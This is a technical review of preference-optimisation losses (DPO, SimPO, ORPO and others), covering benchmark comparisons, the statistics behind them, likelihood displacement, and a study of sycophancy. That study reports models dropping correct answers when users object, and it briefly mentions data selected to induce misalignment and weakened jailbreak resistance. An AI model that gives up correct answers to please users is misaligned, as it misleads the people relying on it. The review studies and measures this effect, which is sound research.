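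Gorbatovski and colleagues also have no measure of "intermediate difficulty" that is independent of the results, so they can call a task too easy or too hard for a model whenever the gap is missing. A larger experiment could test their explanation, which predicts that the gap on UltraFeedback should close again for models well above 8 billion parameters. They trained their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics, where the gap was still wider than at 7 billion.

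## Twenty DPO variants trained with fixed settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tuned none and used only about ten GPU-days. Li trained one small model with DPO and 19 alternatives at default settings, and none beat DPO by a statistically significant amount. Li concludes from this and a smaller comparison across model sizes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size. The result about DPO holds if read narrowly, but the 1-point figure does not fit Li's own data.

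### Twenty scores on GSM8K

All the models are from Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The twenty-loss comparison uses the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Li built the preference pairs from models' own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Every run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and lasted three epochs of 400 micro-batches, with eight prompts per update. If each micro-batch held one prompt, as the listed configuration implies, a run made only 150 updates.

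Li repeated each run with five seeds. A seed is a number that starts a program's random generator, which should determine the order of the training data, among other things. Li tested the model on GSM8K's 1,319 held-out problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt and no randomness in decoding. The model scored 31.16% before preference training.

| Loss | Mean of five runs (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
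|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.318 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
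| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

DPOP is DPO with a penalty that applies when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. The nine losses missing from the table scored between 45.75% and 52.60%.

Nineteen tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce about one false positive even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. ORPO and DPOP differ significantly from DPO only at the original threshold. SimPO is the only loss that still differs significantly after the correction, and it performs worse than DPO.

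### What five runs per loss can detect

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power. Li claims 80% power for differences of 1 percentage point or more, or 0.8 standard deviations between runs.

That is far too optimistic. With five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the t-statistic has to exceed about 4.3, so the observed gap must be at least 2.7 standard deviations. The true gap has to be about 3.4 standard deviations for an 80% chance of observing one that large. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, so the true gap would have to be nearly 8 points. The test would detect a true gap of 0.8 standard deviations about 2% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take nearly 50 runs per loss.

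The table has examples of what such a test misses. AlphaPO finished 8 points below DPO, but the difference was not significant because AlphaPO's runs varied so much. ORPO led DPO by 4.12 points and would have needed a lead of a little over 6 to be significant. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points. Because ORPO is the best of 19 alternatives, luck has probably inflated its score, and the true lead is likely nearer the bottom of that range. But the data are compatible with a lead that most developers would want.

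Testing the losses together is more sensitive than comparing each one with DPO. An analysis of variance compares the variation between the losses' averages with the variation between runs of the same loss. For the 16 losses that keep a reference model, Li's means and standard deviations give a ratio of about 4.4. If the losses were equally good, the ratio would be near 1 and would exceed 3.1 less than once in a thousand experiments. The estimated standard deviation of true quality among the 16 is about 2 points. So these losses seem to differ at the settings Li used, though five runs are too few to establish which ones beat DPO.

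### The seed that never reached the data

These calculations assume that the five runs of each loss are independent, which is doubtful. After the experiments, Li discovered that the component that shuffles the training data had always used a seed of zero instead of the one specified. As a result, for most of the losses in the smaller comparison across model sizes, runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times.

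Li fixed the fault and retrained SFT and four preference losses at that size, with three seeds each.

| Training | Before the fix (%) | Mean after the fix (%) | Range after the fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90–55.19 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01–52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90–53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22–49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85–41.09 |

The order stayed the same, but DPO's original score had been 2 points too high and SimPO's almost 5.

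It is unclear how the fault affected the twenty-loss comparison. For each of 12 losses, the final training loss was identical to the last byte across all five seeds. Identical training followed by deterministic decoding should give identical scores, but every loss in the comparison has a standard deviation of at least 0.60, and Li does not explain the variation. The averages look sound, since those for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO are within 0.7 points of the corrected reruns. The standard deviations, and every p-value that depends on them, are less reliable.

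Li also describes some of the training as pathological, including Cal-DPO's, whose loss values were between 10 and 45. This may be a misunderstanding, because those values would be an improvement on the starting loss. Cal-DPO's squared terms have targets of +5 and −5 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the published formula gives a loss of about 50 before training begins.

### Where the figure of 1 point comes from

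In Li's ranking of design decisions, model size accounts for about 50 points, the type of training for 10, the use of online reinforcement learning rather than offline training for 9, and the choice of loss for 1. The estimate for the loss can't come from the twenty scores, because they span 15.7 points. Without the four losses that have no reference model, the scores still span 7.9 points, and variation between runs would produce about half of that.

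The closest match is the gap between DPO, IPO and KTO, which was 0.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.2 at 1.5 billion. Both figures predate the seed fix. In the corrected runs at 1.5 billion, the three losses are 3.2 points apart. Li reports this gap but does not revise the ranking. At 7 billion, the three losses are 3.6 points apart, or 5.6 with SimPO included.

The larger entries in the ranking come from wider comparisons. The 9-point figure for online training is the gap between DPO and one reinforcement learning method, which scored 58.0%. The same method beat IPO by 5.8 points and plain SFT by 3.6. The choice of loss would be worth 13.6 points, more than online training, if it were measured by the gap between the best and worst offline preference losses, as it would be for a developer choosing a loss at random.

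### A target of 5 nats per token

SimPO accounts for most of that gap, and its settings were unusual. Li trained it with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which sets the target lead per token, $\gamma/\beta$, at 5 nats (natural-log units). At that lead, a typical token of the chosen answer is about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. For Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, which sets the target at 0.56 nats, or a factor of about 1.75.

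A model can hardly reach Li's target. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so the rejected answer's tokens would need an average log-probability below −5, which means typical token probabilities under 0.7%. The rejected answers are attempts at school mathematics by models of the same family, so the model being trained would normally assign them fairly high probabilities.

With the low $\beta$, SimPO also keeps training on pairs it has already learned. Apart from a constant factor that Adam largely cancels, SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g$ is the lead in nats per token.

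| Lead of the chosen answer | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight with β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | below 0.0001 |

Once the chosen answer is 2 nats ahead of the rejected one, a pair has almost no influence on training with Meng and colleagues' values, but keeps nearly all of its influence with Li's. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far training can go.

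Li calls these settings the published defaults of each method, but the SimPO settings match the defaults of a software library instead. The documentation for Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, lists 0.1 for $\beta$, 0.5 for $\gamma$ and $10^{-6}$ for the learning rate. The trainer uses the same default $\beta$ for four different losses, including ones that sum log-probabilities over the whole answer, for which 0.1 is a normal value. PyTorch's SimPO loss has defaults of 2.0 for $\beta$ and 0.5 for $\gamma$, which set a target of 0.25 nats. The default SimPO targets in the two libraries therefore differ by a factor of twenty.

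Researchers who tune SimPO don't find one setting that works everywhere either. Im and colleagues ran separate searches on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and chose a $\gamma$ of 1.6 for Mistral, 0.8 for Llama 3.1 and 0.4 for OLMo, with learning rates between a tenth and a third of Li's. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a fresh search for DPO and SimPO at each of four model sizes, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, with $\gamma/\beta$ between 0.3 and 1.6. (Its criterion was how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, and that always favoured the smallest $\beta$ on offer, so a search can be thorough and still optimise the wrong thing.)

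Poor settings probably don't fully explain why SimPO came last. Meng and colleagues measured GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, using models they had tuned and trained on general chat data.

| Starting model | SFT (%) | ORPO (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 42.2 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 36.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 50.0 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
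| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 64.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

SimPO lowered the GSM8K score of all four models. It was level with DPO on two of them and 5 to 7 points behind on the other two, so SimPO can trail DPO on GSM8K outside Li's settings too, though no gap in this table is as large as Li's 11.5 points. ORPO did better than DPO on three of the four models, as it did in Li's comparison, probably because its SFT term keeps the chosen answers probable.

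### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

The same SimPO settings gave the highest score at the largest model size. Li compared fewer losses in this part of the study. The 1.5-billion column comes from the corrected runs, and the scores in the last column are based on a more lenient way of reading the answer.

| Training | 0.5B (%) | 1.5B (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | 7B, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
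| None | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 | – |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the change to scale and advises developers to prefer SimPO for models of that size. This is hard to reconcile with another recommendation in the same list, that plain DPO is good enough because no variant improves on it.

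SimPO's first place on GSM8K depends on how the final answer is extracted from the model's output. For the main results, Li used strict matching, which accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, the format GSM8K's own solutions use for the final answer. With lenient matching, which takes the last number anywhere in the output, DPO leads and SimPO drops to fourth, 4 points behind DPO.

Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but it could also mean that the model sometimes keeps writing after giving the correct answer. The strict score can be the higher of the two only if some outputs have the right number after the hash signs and a different number at the end. A user would probably regard the extra text as a fault, though not a mathematical one.

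Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.69% on strict matching and 62.93% on the lenient method, so most of its errors under strict matching were formatting errors. In the original runs, SFT, DPO and SimPO scored between 40% and 45% on the lenient method, about 20 points below the untrained model, although SFT and DPO raised the strict score. The scores in the 3B column therefore reflect how well the models followed the answer format more than their arithmetic, and so does much of the apparent gain from 3 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the strict and lenient scores differed by no more than 1.5 points for every loss, so format can't explain SimPO's lower score there.

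The training method also changed with model size. Li trained every parameter of the smaller models, but at 7 billion used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3 billion and found almost no effect. SimPO scored 6.90% with and without it, and SFT's two scores also matched to two decimal places, which is a surprising coincidence for such different procedures. There is no 7-billion run without LoRA for comparison.

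The running times are harder to explain. Training took 12 or 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters and at least 330 minutes at 7 billion, even though the larger models are little more than twice the size and were trained with a method that usually saves computation. The listed configuration is the same for both sizes. If the larger models actually trained for many more steps, the reversal could come from the amount of training.

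Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seeds, so each score there comes from a single run. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points, but the choice of test questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point. SimPO goes from 16 points behind SFT at 1.5 billion parameters to 9 points ahead at 7 billion, a change too large to be noise. With the lenient method, however, SimPO is only 0.7 points ahead of SFT at 7 billion.

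### Scores on tests outside the training data

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that is much harder than GSM8K. The scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the reinforcement learning method spanned 19.3 percentage points on GSM8K but 0.54 on MATH, where DPO scored lowest at 26.50%, SFT highest at 27.04% and SimPO second highest.

The ranking on MATH isn't meaningful, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Li interprets the much narrower spread of scores as evidence that the algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution. That is reasonable, but the spread could be narrow either because all the losses changed the model by the same amount or because none of them changed it. Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, so we can't tell which happened.

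The untrained model was scored on three tests of science knowledge and common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). It averaged 59.30%, and every trained model was within 0.3 points of that. A short training run on school arithmetic therefore barely changed these abilities, whichever loss was used. This is useful evidence about side effects, but weak evidence of how much the losses would differ on tests related to the training data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions, scores differed by several points between losses on harder problems too.

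### What a comparison without tuning can establish

Li likens the result to an earlier finding about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones. GANs also had many competing losses. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them and found no evidence that any consistently beat one of the original versions.

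Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings for each GAN loss on each of four datasets and retrained the best one 50 times, which took nearly seven GPU-years. They found that most losses could reach similar scores given enough tuning, and that the settings suggested by the losses' inventors were not good enough for a comparison. On their account, a weak method can beat a strong one if its settings are searched more widely. Li's experiment leaves out the search that made the GAN losses look alike. Even after that search, some differences remained, with the tuned losses' average errors ranging from 30 to 66 on a dataset of celebrity faces.

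An untuned comparison shows only what happens when a developer changes the loss in a training script and leaves the other settings alone. Li's results are useful to that developer because they show that none of the 19 alternatives dependably improves on DPO for this model and task, and that SimPO at a common library default can seriously harm a small model. A loss that works without adjustment is also valuable, since every extra setting takes time to tune.

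The experiment can't rank the losses as they would perform when tuned, because a low score may come from the loss or from its settings. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't make the comparison equal, because $\beta = 0.1$ keeps IPO much closer to its reference model than it keeps DPO, as the Taylor argument showed. The experiment also used only one model family and one source of training pairs, so even the ranking at default settings may not hold for other models.

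Li argues that tuning 20 losses would take too many runs and would be unlikely to change the outcome. But tuning seems affordable at 1.5 billion parameters. The 100 runs at that size took 30 GPU-hours in total, so trying 12 settings for each loss with a single seed would have taken about 72 GPU-hours of training, or about $216 at the price Li quotes.

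## Sycophancy that spreads under every contrastive loss

The comparisons so far scored models on abilities that preference training is supposed to improve. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured an unwanted side effect, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. This tendency more than doubled under DPO and also increased under all six other preference losses they tried.

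Blank and colleagues call this sycophantic agreement and test for it in two turns. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The score is the percentage of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and all 11 objections. They used only questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly.

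One model switched in 31.6% of cases overall, but its rate for individual objections ranged from 0% to 92%. Six of the 11 objections also include an instruction to correct itself, try again or admit a mistake, so part of the score may reflect obedience to that instruction.

### Chosen answers from a large model, rejected answers from a small one

The main test case is the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model, whose developers released the data and the intermediate models. It switched answers in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after a DPO stage with about 260,000 pairs, and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

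For about 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, wrote every rejected one. No judge compared these answers. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 compared answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

The recipe without a judge comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper hypothesises that a preference pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than the chosen one, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. In its simplest experiment, "better" meant having more bold section headings.

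| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the training answers. DPO pushed it far past that number, towards more or fewer headings depending on the labels.

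The same approach improved general ability. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3 to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B to answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, raised the average to 63.0. With SimPO instead of DPO, the Qwen pairs raised it to 62.4.

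*Olmo 3* (2025) compares DPO with SFT on the same chosen answers, using a development version of the OLMo 3 reasoning model. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO, which paired those same answers with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 72.9.

This method does not restrict the student to learning useful differences. Qwen3-32B is more capable than Qwen3-0.6B, but it is also more sycophantic, with a rate of 13.6% compared with 0.6%.

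### Fifteen pairs of teachers

Blank and colleagues first trained the SFT model on each half of the data. The rate was 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs and 38.1% with the Qwen pairs, the latter higher than with the full mixture. They then had other models rewrite the answers to the same prompts and trained 15 new students on the results, each with a different pair of teachers from the same family (Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3).

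They predicted the student's sycophancy rate from $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that generated the chosen answers and $s_R$ is the rate of the model that generated the rejected ones. This log ratio accounted for 76% of the variance between students. The starkest contrast came from swapping which of the original two Qwen models supplied the chosen answers. The student's rate was 35% according to the main text (38.1% according to the appendix) when Qwen3-32B supplied them, and 0.6% when Qwen3-0.6B did.

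The reversal shows that the direction of the labels matters a great deal, since the prompts, answers and loss were the same in both runs. It is weaker evidence that the teachers' sycophancy passes to the student, because reversing the labels also trained the student to prefer a far less capable model's answers. The student's accuracy on all of MMLU fell to 39.3%, largely because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

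The correlation has a similar weakness, because most of the reported fit depends on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Six of the teacher pairs in the appendix include it, and its very low rate puts those pairs at the extremes of the scale. Excluding them and recalculating from the published rates lowers the variance explained to about 18%, although the remaining ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

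In two pairs the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, which separates the effect of sycophancy from that of size, but the two pairs gave opposite results. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B (46.4% against 27.1%), and the student's rate was 17.9% when the 7B model wrote the chosen answers and 11.9% when the 32B model did, as the sycophancy explanation predicts. Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B (6.7% against 5.3%), but the student's rate was 6.6% with the 4B model's answers chosen and 24.5% with the 14B model's. Some other difference between large and small models must therefore also affect how a student responds to objections.

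A second test, on Tülu 3, held the loss fixed and changed the data. DPO on Tülu's original pairs lowered the SFT model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B rewrote the rejected ones for the same prompts, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

Blank and colleagues left six further objections, which name a specific wrong answer, out of the main score. On these, the rewritten Tülu data lowered the switching rate from 71.4% to 59.7%, although it raised the main score. The OLMo 3 model switched in 97.5% of such cases before DPO and 96.7% after. The large increases therefore came from objections that offer no alternative, and the term "sycophancy" is broader than the change the experiments found.

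### Six other losses on the OLMo 3 pairs

Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT model on the full mixture with each of six more preference losses, and separately with SFT on only the chosen answers. One of the six, APO-Down, is a variant of APO-Zero meant for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected answer more. The last column gives the share of second answers from which the test could not extract a choice.

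| Training | Type | Sycophantic agreement (%) | Unreadable second answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | not contrastive | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO, length-normalised | pairwise | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| KTO | pointwise | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | pairwise | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | pairwise, with SFT term | 44.1 | 0.1 |
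| APO-Down | mixed | 44.5 | 48.9 |

Every contrastive loss produced a sycophancy rate at least as high as DPO's. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate by 8.8 points, 46% of DPO's 19.1-point increase. Imitating the chosen answers can therefore explain part of the increase, but the rest appears only when training also uses the rejected answers.

APO-Down's figure needs the most caution because it excludes nearly half of the second answers, which were unreadable. If every unreadable answer was really a refusal to switch, and these answers were spread evenly over the objections, APO-Down would fall to about 23%, hardly above SFT. DPO would fall to 30%, IPO to 31%, and KTO and APO-Zero to 29%. The main result holds for five of the six losses even under this harsh assumption.

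The ranking among the contrastive losses is much less informative. Blank and colleagues kept most of OLMo 3's settings but adjusted some to the ranges recommended for each loss, so the runs differ in more than the loss. DPO used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 5, applied to per-token averages. ORPO's learning rate was eight times as high as DPO's, which could account for its high score. SFT's was five times as high as DPO's, so a low learning rate does not explain SFT's smaller effect. The paper does not report how far each model moved from the SFT model in KL divergence.

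The run labelled IPO may not be the IPO of Azar and colleagues. The paper cites a different method with the same initials, and its appendix lists "cpo-alpha" as 1.0. Hugging Face's CPO trainer has a setting of that name, which controls an added SFT term. If Blank and colleagues used that trainer, their IPO keeps the original's squared loss but adds the SFT term and uses no reference model.

The broader finding still holds, because the losses in the table differ in nearly every way that the earlier experiments examined. Even KTO and APO-Zero finished within two points of DPO, although pointwise losses had done worse than pairwise ones in the chat tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues. A developer could not expect to remove this side effect by switching from DPO to one of the other losses in the table.

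However, the comparison of all six losses used only one dataset. Blank and colleagues varied the teachers and reversed the labels only with DPO. Reversing the labels would probably have much the same effect with KTO or SimPO, because their updates are similar to DPO's, but nobody has tested this.

### How a contrast can exceed both teachers

The student trained on the original Qwen pair ended at 38.1%, although its teachers' own rates were 13.6% and 0.6%. Imitation can't easily produce that, but a log-ratio objective can. Suppose that teacher $C$ writes every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given one answer from each, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that $y_1$ is the chosen answer as

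$$\log \frac{p_C(y_1 \mid x)}{p_R(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_C(y_2 \mid x)}{p_R(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Ordinary DPO, without length normalisation, models the same log-odds as $\beta$ times the difference between the answers' log-ratios, $\beta(\rho_1 - \rho_2)$. The loss is lowest when the two expressions agree for every pair of answers, which means that

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

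Suppose $C$ gives a certain answer to a prompt 10% of the time, $R$ gives it 1% of the time, and the student starts at 12%. SFT on $C$'s answers would pull the student down towards 10%. The effect of DPO depends on how often $C$ gives the answer only in comparison with $R$. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the student's odds of giving that answer by 11, the ratio of $C$'s odds to $R$'s, and takes the student to 60%.

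The gradients show why the pointwise losses act alike. At the start of training, the average update under DPO is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim C}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim R}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the two teachers do something equally often, its effect cancels. KTO and APO-Zero initially weight the two answers equally, so they start in the same direction. SFT has only the first term, which is zero on average if the student already writes exactly as $C$ does. The second term would still push such a student away from $R$.

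Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In their setting, the expected update points along the difference between the two teachers' parameter vectors, each scaled to length one. This update can improve a student that is already better than both teachers, as long as the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's own.

The formula for the ideal model applies only to the kinds of prompts in the training data, which include almost no users objecting to a correct answer. To predict sycophancy, Blank and colleagues replace the ratio $p_C/p_R$ with the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates. This assumes that a student that becomes more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B on ordinary prompts will also do so when a user objects. The 15 teacher pairs give this assumption some support, but it does not follow from the loss.

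### Why filtering the data did little

Blank and colleagues found no clear examples of preference pairs that teach sycophancy, so there were no obvious pairs to delete as a remedy. In the multi-turn conversations, a user corrected a fact in only 11 cases, and none of those rewarded the model for giving up a correct answer. An AI judge also looked for answers that endorsed a user's false claim. When only one answer in a pair did so, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data discourage sycophancy.

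They then tried a method from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). It averages the difference between a model's internal activations before and after DPO on the unwanted behaviour. For each training pair, it then computes the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected answers, and removes the pairs whose difference points most nearly in the same direction as that average. On OLMo 2, removing 30,000 of 378,341 pairs had cut compliance with harmful requests by 63% when the prompt contained a distractor. On OLMo 3, removing 60,000 pairs barely changed the sycophancy rate.

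Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs helps to explain this.

| Qwen pairs used for DPO | Sycophantic agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 | 27.3 |
| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |
| about 125,000 (all) | 38.1 |

Removing 60,000 Qwen pairs at random would leave about 65,000, enough on this curve for a rate of nearly 30%. A filter could do much better only if the pairs it removed contributed far more than their share. The filter's failure therefore rules out a small group of pairs being responsible for the sycophancy, but some pairs could still matter moderately more than others.

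A further test used logit-linear selection to find such pairs directly. This method scores a pair by how much a system prompt raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Here the prompt told the model to yield to social pressure. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. Blank and colleagues suggest changing the teachers instead, so that the chosen and rejected answers come from models with similar sycophancy rates.

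### Related tests on other data and behaviours

Logit-linear selection worked better on older preference data from more varied sources. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to select pairs from Tulu 2.5 that would encourage sycophancy or misalignment. DPO on the selected pairs increased the targeted trait more than training on random pairs did in all five student models, four of which were unrelated to the model that had scored the pairs.

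Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, follows the teachers less consistently. Qwen 2.5 3B is less resistant than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and when Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's, Tülu's average resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. But the score also fell, to 82.0, when they used two Llama models and trained Tülu to prefer the answers of the more resistant one.

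Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined the habits that a fixed pair of teachers brings into the data. If one teacher uses a feature such as bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the other in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70% regardless of the quality of the answers, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it.

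In experiments by Curci and colleagues, training on answers from a single pair of models also seemed to harm general ability. An OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on judged answers from many models, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on answers from single pairs. This conflicts with the gains that Geng and colleagues reported for larger students. Using more than two generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the gain for most of the models that Curci and colleagues tested. They trained only with length-normalised DPO, and the tests of selected pairs and jailbreak resistance also used DPO, so these studies provide evidence about the choice of teachers but not the choice of loss.

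## When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −1 to both the chosen and the rejected answer to a prompt, and DPO training lowers these to −3 and −5 respectively. The margin grows by 2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. But the chosen answer's probability drops from 37% to 5%, and the rejected answer's from 37% to under 1%. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 26% to 94%.

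Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training has reduced the loss. They call it benign if the answers that become more probable are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A purely pairwise loss can't prevent displacement because it depends only on the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −1 to −3, and the rejected answer's ends at −5. The loss would be the same at −0.5 and −2.5, where the chosen answer has a probability of 61%. An added SFT term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, separates the two outcomes because it rises by $2\alpha$ in the first and falls by $0.5\alpha$ in the second. In this example, any $\alpha$ above about 0.05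 makes the total loss in the first outcome higher than before training.

### Yes, No and Never

A small step along $g_w - g_l$, the direction the pairwise losses share, changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$. The log-probability falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is large enough.

Training can move probability from the preferred answer to a third one, as an invented example shows. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by a fixed vector for each token, the unembedding, to get that token's score (its logit). In this example each vector is a single number, and the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding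 of "No" minus that of "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = +1. If the hidden embedding increases by 2, the logits change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −4 for "Never". Starting probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% become 87%, 13% and 0.2%. The logit margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" gains most of the probability because its unembedding lies further in the same direction.

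Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model whose hidden embeddings are free parameters. They also tested it on real models with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each row of the table gives the lowest probability that the preferred token reached, averaged over ten runs.

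| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability before | Lowest after | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | a variant of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of Yes |
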